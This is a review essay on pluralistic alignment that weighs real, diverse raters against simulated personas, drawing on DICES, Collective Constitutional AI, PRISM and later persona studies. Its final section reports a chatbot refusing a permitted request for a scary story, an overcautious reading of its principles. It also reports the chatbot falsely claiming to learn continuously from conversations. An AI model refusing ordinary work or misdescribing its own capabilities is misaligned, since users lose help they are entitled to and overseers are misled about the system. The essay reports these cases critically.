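# The Case for Real, Diverse People in Pluralistic Alignment: DICES, Collective Constitutional AI and PRISM

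## Whose values, and the proposal to simulate the people who hold them

Pluralistic alignment tries to make an AI system serve people with different values, rather than assuming they share one set. The problem is greatest for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because one model answers people across countries, religions and political parties. No single answer will suit all of them on questions such as whether abortion is wrong or whether a joke is offensive. A developer who wants a model to respect that range of views needs a source for them.

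Three projects asked people for their views. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), from a team based mostly at Google, contains safety judgements on chatbot conversations from large and deliberately varied groups of raters. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a joint effort of the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, reports an experiment in which about a thousand American adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), from Oxford, links the survey answers of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of live conversations with 21 models.

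Other researchers have since proposed replacing most of these people with a language model that answers as they would. That proposal is easier to judge once we know what the people contribute.

### Two routes from people to a model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust its behaviour, and people's judgements can enter at that stage in two ways.

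The older route is human feedback, meaning people's ratings, choices or comments on a model's answers. In preference fine-tuning, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such picks a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The usual scoring rule, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties scores to choices. If u(a) and u(b) are the scores of answers a and b, the chance that a rater picks a is

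exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. The formula has one score per answer and no term for the person choosing.

The second route uses written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had the model do the labelling. In the first stage of training, the model answers prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies. For example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The developers then instruct the model to criticise its reply and to rewrite it. The new version calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They repeat this for several rounds, each with a principle drawn at random,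 and fine-tune the model on the final rewrites. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to each prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on these choices, as they would on human ones.

Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness but used none for harmlessness. Preference fine-tuning typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, whereas their constitution had about ten principles. People's judgement about harm therefore enters mainly through the wording of those principles. In a footnote, they concede that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

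### What pooling loses

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of pluralistic alignment. It criticises preference fine-tuning for fitting a model to the "average" human preference and so treating disagreement between people as noise. It defines three ways a model could do better. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out every reasonable answer to a question (the "Overton window" is the term in political science for the range of acceptable opinion). A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective a user or developer specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so if 30 per cent of Japanese adults would answer no, the model answers no 30 per cent of the time. A 2026 review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still sorts the field's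 methods into these three categories.

Sorensen and colleagues also measured the flattening by comparing models' answers to international opinion surveys with the spread of answers in real populations, before and after alignment training. On a scale where zero means an identical spread, Google's Gemma rose after training from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan. Scores also rose for every other model they tested on those surveys, though some rose only slightly.

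*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a clear example of how a minority view disappears. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who sometimes choose between information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and other content. Suppose 80 per cent of the customers come from high-income families and choose the other content, while the remaining 20 per cent choose the grant information. The reward model is trained on these choices without data on income, and it learns to rate the grant information lower. The chatbot then mentions the grant less often, even to the students who most need to know about it.

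Every rater in this example answered honestly, and the loss comes from how their answers are counted. Suppose the grant information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and wastes 1 point's worth of a high-income student's reading time. Showing it has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet it loses four comparisons out of five. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the usual method ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives and ignores how much each rater cared. They call the missing incomes "hidden context", and an obvious remedy is to record who is answering and to hear from enough people of each kind.

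### How a model plays a participant

Aroyo and colleagues describe preserving such variety as "often expensive and laborious". Constitutional AI had already replaced human raters with a model for one kind of label. Simulation goes further by having the model label in the role of a particular person.

A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so it continues a description of a devout grandmother in a farming village differently from a description of a student activist. To simulate a participant, a researcher writes such a description (age, country, beliefs and so on), called the persona prompt, places it before the question and instructs the model to answer as that person would. The researcher then supplies two answers, asks which one the person would prefer, and records the choice as if a rater had made it. The researcher can simulate another participant with the same model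 by changing the description.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025), from the company SynthLabs and Stanford University, built a whole population this way in *PERSONA*. They began with census microdata, the records of individual respondents to a US Census Bureau survey. The totals in ordinary census tables reveal little about which traits occur together in one person. The team took a set of attributes from the records and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to remove profiles that contradicted themselves, about 8.5 per cent. They then added personality scores based on published frequencies, along with values, quirks and mannerisms from a hand-made list, and used GPT-4 to fill in the open-ended parts. This produced 1,586 synthetic people. One is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, a liberal Democrat with an income of $178,900 and a green thumb. Another is a ten-year-old who hums while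 concentrating and whose profile includes the entry "Too young to have political views".

Castricato and colleagues took their questions from the 8,011 prompts in PRISM, which were written by real people. They dropped prompts that had fewer than five words or no question mark, then had GPT-4 remove those unlikely to divide opinion, which left 3,868.

Each persona then received 200 questions. GPT-4 first answered each question without the profile, as if for a "representative" user. It then used the profile to criticise that answer from the persona's standpoint and rewrite it. The procedure closely resembles Constitutional AI, with a person's profile in place of a principle. The dataset pairs each original answer with its rewrite, which is marked as preferred, for a total of 317,200 pairs across 1,586 personas.

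The team assumed that a persona would always prefer the answer rewritten for it, so no real or simulated person chose between the answers at this step. When the team had GPT-4 play the personas and choose, the assumption held 96 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 had also done the rewriting. The critique prompt also told GPT-4, for every persona, that the person "prefers short answers" and would hate a long suggestion, although no census recorded that preference.

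### How far the checks on PERSONA go

To compare language models' role-play with people's, Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one of 20 personas, four people to a persona. Each person answered ten questions in character. The team then compared the majority answer for each persona with the choices of models playing the same role, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For GPT-4 they report values mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, conventionally considered substantial agreement. They also report that Llama-3 70b and Mistral Large agreed with the humans more than GPT-4 did. In a separate analysis, the team added attributes to short profiles one at a time and found that no single attribute dominated the choices.

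The 80 people in the human check were told to set their own preferences aside and answer as the persona would. The check therefore measures whether people and a model interpret a description in the same way, and a better model would not change that. If both rely on the same stereotype of an elderly Filipino-American Democrat, agreement goes up, even though no actual person of that description gave their own views.

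PERSONA's main advantage is repeatability. PRISM's participants rated answers from models available in late 2023. A developer with a new model cannot show its answers to the same people in the same state of mind, and so cannot compare two training methods on equal terms. Simulated participants are always available and can rate answers written after the participants were created. No fixed set of human ratings can cover new answers, however large the survey.

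The cost argument is looser. Castricato and colleagues describe their testbed as scalable and say it needs no human participants, but they don't give a price for either method. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so wages for 1,500 people would come to just under £16,000, before platform fees and staff time. A large developer could afford that once but could hardly repeat it for every experimental version of a model, which is where simulation would save a substantial amount.

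The personas closely match the US census on the traits the team compared, but that doesn't show whether they give the answers their real counterparts would give. Castricato and colleagues warn that the personas are all American, that Americans may already be over-represented in training data, and that role-play may work less well for marginalised groups. Much of the field is less careful. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used synthetic personas and found that only 35 per cent discussed how representative the personas were. One improvement is to start from real individuals, as Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos do in *MPTA*, where they build personas from people's answers to large surveys of values.

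### Simulated people at the moment of answering

The most ambitious version of the proposal uses simulated participants while the chatbot is in use, as well as in training and testing. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* calls this simulation-augmented generation. A user asks, for example, whether a country should have mandatory military service. The model selects a suitable population, queries simulations of individuals from it, and combines their views into one reply that also discloses whom it consulted. A human panel could not do this in the seconds a user is willing to wait. Models are meant to act as "faithful mirrors of society" and leave the user to decide.

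Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) work out the mathematics in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*. Their standard is proportional representation, so a group that makes up 30% of the population and agrees on what it values is entitled to 30% of the viewpoints behind the reply. Under their assumptions about how people's preferences are structured, a random sample of perhaps 1,000 simulated individuals can represent a population of millions, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the population. The model needs to query only about ten of the 1,000 for any one question.

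The proofs justify generalizing from a sample to a nation, but not from a simulation to the person, since the guarantee weakens as the gap between the two widens. The experiments by Kraiczy and colleagues also measure how well the simulated pool is represented, not how well humans are. Sorensen and colleagues had earlier taken a similar position. They accepted that alignment may need computed stand-ins for a jury of people, but wanted human annotators to validate the evaluation.

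### What the three human projects argued against

The DICES, Collective Constitutional AI and PRISM papers contain very little defence of using real people rather than simulated ones. Aroyo and colleagues object to safety datasets that assume a single correct answer and settle it with three to five raters per conversation. Huang and colleagues object to developers being the "sole deciders" of how a model behaves. Neither group discusses simulated participants in the main text.

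Kirk and colleagues come closest to addressing the proposal to simulate people, though they mention it only in passing. They mainly criticize feedback from a "generic human", which typically means small or biased samples of crowdworkers and technology enthusiasts, with little or nothing to link a rating to the person who gave it. They note that the cost of collecting human data creates an incentive to scrape preferences from websites or simulate people with language models. They even suggest that PRISM could help with simulation, by calibrating models that act as judges against a more diverse pool of raters.

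The dates explain much of this. Kirk and colleagues collected their data in November and December 2023, and Castricato and colleagues first released PERSONA in July 2024, three months after the PRISM paper. Direct tests of simulated participants on the human projects' data came later. *SimBench* (2025), for example, uses 990 of the DICES conversations.

The three papers were not written to argue against simulation, so their reasons for recruiting real people have to be adapted to that question, and some apply better than others. The objection to narrow samples counts against simulation only if simulated participants are also narrow, which researchers can measure. Kirk and colleagues also hold that participation is a matter of justice and requires "being asked and being heard". This reason applies even if a simulation is perfectly accurate, because the people it simulates still haven't been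 asked.

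## DICES: over a hundred people judge the same conversations

Aroyo and colleagues recruited many raters for DICES because people disagree about what a chatbot can safely say, and they wanted to record that disagreement. If a language model could reproduce it faithfully, the model's ratings would serve the same purpose. Unlike the argument from justice, this argument for using real people therefore depends on how well simulation works.

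### What the raters did

Aroyo and colleagues drew two samples from about 8,000 conversations, each at most five turns long, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For DICES-990, 173 raters in India and the United States each judged some of the 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings on 24 safety questions. DICES-350 is smaller but better suited to comparing people. Its 123 raters, all in the United States, each judged all 350 conversations on 16 questions, so differences between raters can't be due to their having seen different conversations.

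The team aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, crossing three age bands with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latinx and White). It then removed 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Among the 104 who remained, the four ethnic groups had 21 to 25 people each, and another 13 raters were multiracial. The age bands were less even, with 49 raters in Generation Z, the youngest, and fewer than 30 in each of the other two.

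The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Raters could answer each one yes, no or unsure. A rater's overall verdict was unsafe if any answer was "yes", unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe if every answer was "no". Just over 60 per cent of the 36,400 verdicts were safe, 33 per cent unsafe and 6 per cent unsure.

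Each conversation also has a label from Google's trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34 per cent of conversations. Experts labelled 30 per cent of all conversations unsafe that the majority considered safe, and the reverse happened in only 4 per cent. These figures give little support to the idea that a diverse crowd catches harms that experts miss. Part of the gap may come from the majority rule, since a conversation that 45 per cent of raters find unsafe still counts as safe.

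Diverse raters can also find harm that trained raters miss. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh et al., 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people of varied age, gender and ethnicity rated 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. Raters trained in safety policy had already passed many images that the diverse raters found harmful, especially images with biased content. This happened less with violent or sexual content. Recognizing bias often takes cultural knowledge that a policy document leaves out, which would explain why the diverse raters' judgments added most there.

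### What a small panel hides

Suppose a third of all potential raters would find a conversation unsafe, and a developer asks three of them at random. The chance that exactly two say "unsafe" is 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) = 6/27, and the chance that all three do is 1/27. A majority of the panel therefore calls the conversation unsafe 7 times in 27, or about 26 per cent of the time. All three raters agree 9 times in 27, and the dataset then shows no disagreement, even though the population is split two to one.

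A bigger panel does not help if the developer still takes a majority vote. If a third of people would call a reply unsafe, the chance of an "unsafe" verdict falls to 21 per cent with five raters and close to zero with a hundred, because a larger sample reproduces the majority view more reliably. DICES also provides the number of raters who object. With 104 independent raters, their share will usually be within about nine percentage points of the true third. The developer must still decide whether one objector in three is enough to block a reply, but can do so knowing the split.

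### Disagreement as information, and as noise

Aroyo and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for differences between raters because it implies that the differences should be removed. They treat age, gender and ethnicity as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. If those experiences shape what a person finds threatening or insulting, averaging the ratings discards information that a developer needs about the chatbot's users.

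They also concede that they cannot fully separate sincere differences from noise, meaning raters' mistakes, badly designed questions and poor-quality conversations. The one-"yes" rule makes noise matter more, because a single mistake can turn a safe verdict into an unsafe one. Take a rater who considers a conversation safe but has a 2 per cent chance of ticking "yes" by mistake on each of the 16 questions. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28 per cent, which is not far below the 33 per cent of unsafe verdicts in the data. Filtering out careless raters reduces the problem, but it could also exclude a person who sincerely saw nothing wrong in any of the conversations, since their answers would look the same as those of someone who just clicked through.

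Random slips should not follow social lines, however, so one way to look for sincere disagreement is to ask whether people from the same group rate alike. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, a paper by much the same team, do this with the 104 raters of DICES-350. Their measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0. From it they build an index for each group:

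group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index above 1 means that a group's members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the team randomly shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times, leaving the ratings in place, and counted how often a shuffled group's index was at least as extreme as the real group's.

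| Group in DICES-350 | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latinx women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| All Latinx raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

All six indices are significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Neither age nor gender is significant on its own, but gender matters a good deal in combination with ethnicity. White men gave nearly three "safe" verdicts for every "unsafe" one, compared with about two to one in the whole pool. Asian women agreed with people outside their group more than with each other, so the category doesn't represent a single view of safety.

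These results are suggestive at best. After Prabhakaran and colleagues corrected for the many comparisons they ran, only the White men's index remained significant, and it was based on nine people. The groups that matter also change with the task, so a developer cannot use one list of important groups for every question. In a second dataset, where about 4,300 people in 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were, region and age both made a clear difference.

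### How little a description predicts

The size of these effects matters for simulation because a persona prompt usually consists of the same kind of facts. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regression to estimate how much of the variance in subjective ratings was explained by the raters' recorded traits. They analysed ten sets of ratings, not including DICES, on matters such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The traits explained under 10 per cent of the variance in nine sets and 10.6 per cent in the other. For comparison, traits and attitudes explained about 72 per cent of the variance in Americans' presidential votes in 2012.

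Hu and Collier then gave language models the same traits in persona prompts, which improved predictions only slightly and inconsistently. With a persona, GPT-4 predicted irony ratings slightly better and toxicity ratings slightly worse. On questions from the American election survey, the models did well when traits explained much of the variance in answers, and one of the best models captured 81 per cent of the variance that the regression could explain. When traits explained less than a tenth of the variance, predictions from personas were close to useless.

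All these models date from 2023, and newer ones may make better use of a description. The regression also ignored combinations of traits, such as those in the table above, so the ceiling may be somewhat higher. But no model can tell apart two people whose descriptions are identical. A second explanation from Hu and Collier, based partly on work by Wang and colleagues, is that models tend to portray a group as uniform. If so, 20 simulated Asian women could agree with each other far more than the nine real ones in DICES did.

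In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) trained a network that sends each rating through different sub-networks depending on the rater's demographics. Across five datasets, it did best where demographics predicted the ratings well. They found only a weak demographic signal in DICES-350, where a fine-tuned Llama model without those sub-networks predicted individual raters' ratings better.

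This is a problem for DICES as well as for persona prompts. If ethnicity and age explain so little, a panel recruited only to fill demographic quotas may still miss most of the range of opinion, because most of it lies within groups. The problem is worse for persona prompts, though. A recruited Latinx woman brings her temper, politics and experience of online abuse to the task whether or not anyone recorded them, while a simulated one is based only on the description and whatever the model associates with it. Asking people more about their values and experience would improve both the personas and the choice of whom to recruit.

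Group differences that explain only a small share of the variance can also change the verdict in particular cases. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group in DIVE and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the two panels usually judged differently. Out of 450 images and prompts in the "bias" category, Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that panels of other raters passed. That is around one in 17, which would barely affect an average, but a developer would want to know about them before release.

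### Models in the raters' place

DIVE also directly tests persona prompts. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small, 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model to rate the images as a member of each demographic group would. They compared its scores with the group's own using Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.024 without demographics in the prompt and 0.23 with them.

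The tenfold rise is less impressive than it sounds because the starting correlation, 0.024, was so low. With the plain prompt, the model's scores had almost no relation to anyone's judgement, even on images that most people would rate alike. Adding a persona raised the correlation to between 0.22 and 0.25 for every broad group, and adding example ratings did not consistently raise it further. The same pattern would appear if any persona improved the model's ratings in general, whichever group it described. A stronger test would check whether a Black woman's persona matches Black women better than it matches White men. Rastogi and colleagues call the model's ability to simulate these ratings low, and note that they tried only small open models.

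*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) uses much stronger models and DICES-350 itself to test whether a model can replace one human rater without making the panel's ratings less consistent. The procedure draws three human ratings for each conversation, replaces one at random with the model's, and computes Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels. It repeats this 300 times on resampled conversations. The model passes if, with 95 per cent confidence, the mixed panel's disagreement is no more than a tenth greater than the human panel's.

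Eleven models took the test on DICES-350. With each model using its best prompt, four passed when the human ratings came from the whole pool: two from Google (Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemma-3-12B) and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within each of 13 groups, by age, education, gender and ethnicity. Only Gemma-3-12B, an open model far smaller than the leading commercial ones, passed in all of them. The other three failed for Latinx raters, and Luna failed in two more groups, which the pooled result alone would not have shown.

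The failures were narrow, and a model that faces 13 tests may fail one by chance. The test is also stricter for groups whose raters agree more with each other. It lets a mixed panel's agreement fall below human agreement by a tenth of the human disagreement. Human agreement in the whole pool is only 0.20, so disagreement is 0.80 and the threshold for a mixed panel is about 0.12. White raters agree at 0.14, which lowers the threshold to about 0.05. The Latinx group is the hardest to pass because its raters agree most, at 0.25, which raises the threshold to about 0.18. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where agreement is below 0.2, as it is in eight of their 13 groups. They also included the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had rejected, which may have added noise.

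Even a clean pass would be little evidence of pluralism. The models received the task's definition and guidelines and gave one label per conversation, so Gemma-3-12B passed in every group with a single set of answers. It can stand in for a typical rater on what the groups' judgements have in common, but one set of answers cannot show how the groups differ. The test also accepts a model that makes a panel more uniform than people are. Omar and colleagues say this is the wrong standard when the aim is to represent different perspectives. They propose a stricter version that fails a model for adding too much agreement as well as too little, but so far they have tried it only on simulated data.

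### Correcting personas with a few human ratings

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines many persona ratings with a limited number of human ones, so a developer need not pay a hundred people for every test or rely on personas alone. The method addresses a common mismatch between the people and conversations in the human ratings and those in actual use.

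It has two parts. First, a statistical model learns to predict human ratings from the persona's rating, the rater's traits and the content. Second, a set of weights makes each human rating count for more if it comes from a kind of person or conversation that the sample under-represents, including people who tend to drop out. The estimate is then

average predicted rating in the target population + weighted average of (human rating − predicted rating)

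If predictions of harmfulness average 2.1 on a four-point scale, and the people who did rate gave scores 0.3 higher than predicted after weighting, the corrected estimate is 2.4. The method is called "doubly robust" because either a good predictor or good weights can make up for the other being poor, but the guarantee fails if both are poor.

Guerdan and colleagues tried this on 300 DICES conversations with 25 human ratings each. They deliberately made the human sample unrepresentative and, in the main experiment, created persona ratings by adding controlled errors to human ones. Persona ratings alone missed the true average by 0.34 points, the unadjusted human sample by 0.10, and the combined estimate by 0.02. The combined estimate's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 86 per cent of the time, but intervals from either source alone never did. The team also used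 real models as personas. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.43 and GPT-4o Mini's at 0.23, and GPT-5 gave more reliable intervals.

This improves aggregate accuracy, meaning how well simulated participants reproduce a group's overall result. In principle, the method can also estimate how widely a group's ratings spread, which is closer to what Aroyo and colleagues wanted. It doesn't improve individual accuracy, meaning how well a simulated participant reproduces the answers of the person it represents. It also assumes that people with the same recorded traits would, on average, rate the same content alike whether or not they were in the sample. If older Latinx women who sign up for rating work are more tolerant than those who never would, and the recorded traits don't distinguish the two groups, reweighting can't correct for the difference.

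## Collective Constitutional AI: about a thousand Americans write principles for a chatbot

The raters in DICES answered safety questions that Google's team had written. Huang and colleagues involved the public earlier, by asking people to propose the rules. They turned the proposals with the broadest support into a constitution, the list of principles used in Constitutional AI, and trained a chatbot on it. They asked real people mainly because they were concerned with who is entitled to set such rules, a question that an accurate simulation of the public doesn't obviously answer.

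### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools did not track race, so the team could not balance the sample on it. The team also admitted only people who had recently both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without a screen had attracted spam. Huang and colleagues assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen required more than having heard of ChatGPT, and it probably favoured enthusiasts and worriers.

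Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The team supplied 21 statements to start with, because people in pilots without examples had been confused about what to propose. Seven of the 21 were based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person.

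The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they judged irrelevant, leaving 275 statements. For example, they cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The average participant voted on at most one in seven of the remaining statements.

The team selected the statements with the broadest support and merged those that overlapped, for example reducing ten statements about bias and objectivity to four. They then rewrote each remaining statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution has 75 principles.

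### Consensus in place of a majority

To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the agreement rates of the different camps among the voters. Polis finds these camps from the votes alone. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into groups. Here it found two, so the score for a statement s was

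GAC(s) = P(agree with s in group A) × P(agree with s in group B)

The paper reports groups of 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094, which is more than the 1,002 participants it reports elsewhere. Suppose 99 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score would be 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495, below the cut-off of 0.723, so the team would drop it even though about 82 per cent of all participants agree with it. A statement with 86 per cent agreement in both groups would score 0.74 and stay.

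This largely answers the charge of majority rule. To pass, a statement needs at least 72.3 per cent support in each group. The team had supplied one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of consensus between the groups.

But the protection covers only the camps that the algorithm finds. Suppose 5 per cent of each camp reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily, even if the objectors all belong to one religion or share a disability. Huang and colleagues could not have noticed such a pattern because they did not break the votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that would catch some of these cases, because it is based on the lowest support in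 any segment of the population, including segments by ethnicity, religion and political party.

The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 ideas too, which put the cut-off at 0.723. That score would have been much harder to reach if the algorithm had found three camps, since 86 per cent support in each would score only 0.64.

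A rule that selects for consensus also gives little guidance where people disagree, which is where pluralistic alignment is hardest. Huang and colleagues report that few statements divided participants sharply, and take this as a sign that public input could overcome partisan divides. That seems optimistic, because the list includes statements that few people would likely dispute, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". They acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

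### How the public's model differed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's principles and the other the "Standard" constitution Anthropic had published for its Claude models. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

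| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, knowledge and language (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from US raters who chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply. The paper labels the score in the last row "harmfulness" in its table but harmlessness in its text, then concludes that people found the Standard model slightly more "helpful". Since the raters were choosing the more harmless model, they probably slightly preferred the Standard one for harmlessness. The 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons and was only just statistically significant.

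The clearest gain was on BBQ, a test for social stereotypes. It asks questions whose context doesn't contain enough information for an answer, and checks whether the model answers with a stereotype. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. That improvement fits the principle on accessibility, but only one model was trained on each constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

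When Huang and colleagues compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with Americans' own, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. They think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the model was following its constitution, because participants had asked for impartiality. It did worse by Sorensen and colleagues' distributional standard, but it may have come closer to what people want from a chatbot. Simulated participants could therefore reproduce Americans' political opinions perfectly and still be wrong about how Americans want a chatbot to discuss politics.

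### Could a simulated public make the rules legitimate?

Huang and colleagues object to developers deciding alone, and draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He argues that alignment should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, using a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People who dislike some of the resulting principles may still accept them if they had the same chance as everyone else to propose and vote.

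A simulation that accurately reproduced all 38,252 votes would produce the same constitution. It would still fall short of Gabriel's standard, just as a perfect election forecast would not give the predicted winner the right to take office, because nobody would have had a chance to propose or vote on anything.

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues develop this objection in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024). They reviewed 16 papers and products that propose or test replacing human participants with AI, and found four main motives: saving time, cutting costs, diversifying data and sparing people from harmful material. Constitutional AI is on their list because it replaces human labels with a model's. Agnew and colleagues grant that better models may overcome the practical obstacles, such as invented facts, poor coverage of minority opinion and values fixed at the time of training.

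Their deeper objection would apply even with those improvements. Following the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein, they hold that real participation redistributes power. A participant can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report a developer's misconduct to a journalist. When a model simulates the participant, the developer gains some of those powers and others disappear. They are especially troubled when developers simulate marginalised groups to make up for having excluded them.

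A defender of simulation could reply that the 1,002 participants were also stand-ins for the public. They were a tiny fraction of Americans, and nobody elected them. Even the participants had little power by Arnstein's standard. They could propose rules and vote on them, but they did not approve the final text and had no say over whether Anthropic would use it. This weakens the claim that the procedure made the constitution legitimate, but it doesn't justify simulation, because the participants could still propose something no researcher had thought of, or refuse to take part. The argument from legitimacy favours real people to the extent that their decisions bind the developer. If the developer ignores the result, people would lose very little by being replaced with a simulation.

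Another reply is to give people control over their own simulations. Agnew and colleagues allow that some communities may want to give up their role, provided someone asks them. Fell (2026) tried something close to this in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, with 12 people in the UK, on household energy. Each participant corrected a written description of themselves and tested and refined an agent based on it. The participant and the agent then separately answered the same new questions. Most participants felt their agents represented them well, but the agents' answers matched theirs only some of the time, and the agents were more alike and more decisive than the people.

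Fell concludes that taking part can act as an "overtrust engine", because people trust an agent they helped to build and stop looking for its mistakes. A study of twelve people is too small to show how common this is. But few people have settled views on energy tariffs, and the same is probably true of rules for chatbots, so they would struggle to notice when an agent had misrepresented them. Anyone who didn't notice would be consenting based on a false belief about what the agent would say.

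Simulation is safer when it is used to prepare a consultation. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) defends this kind of supporting role but rejects using models to replace human participants. For instance, simulated participants could have tested the instructions that confused people in Huang and colleagues' pilots, and real people would still have cast all the votes.

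### The model interprets the principles

Participants' influence ended with the wording of the principles. During training, a model decided which of two answers better fitted a principle, and it did this far more often than any person voted. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models in this position to judges, who must apply general language to cases its writers did not foresee. Konya and colleagues point to the principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". Deciding which qualities are good is a value judgement, so a principle this vague leaves the model much of the power that the consultation was meant to give the public.

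Huang and colleagues' own examples show that a model can apply a principle in ways participants may not have intended. One principle asks for the response that is "least scary". When a user requested a very scary story about death, the public's model declined, while the Standard model wrote one. The participants who wanted an AI not to be scary probably didn't mean to ban scary stories. Another principle favours answers that show learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve", whereas the Standard model correctly said that it did not learn from its conversations. The constitution also includes truthfulness as a principle, but it doesn't rank its principles, so the model had to resolve the conflict. The researchers picked prompts likely to bring out differences, so these examples don't show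 how often such conflicts or misreadings occur.

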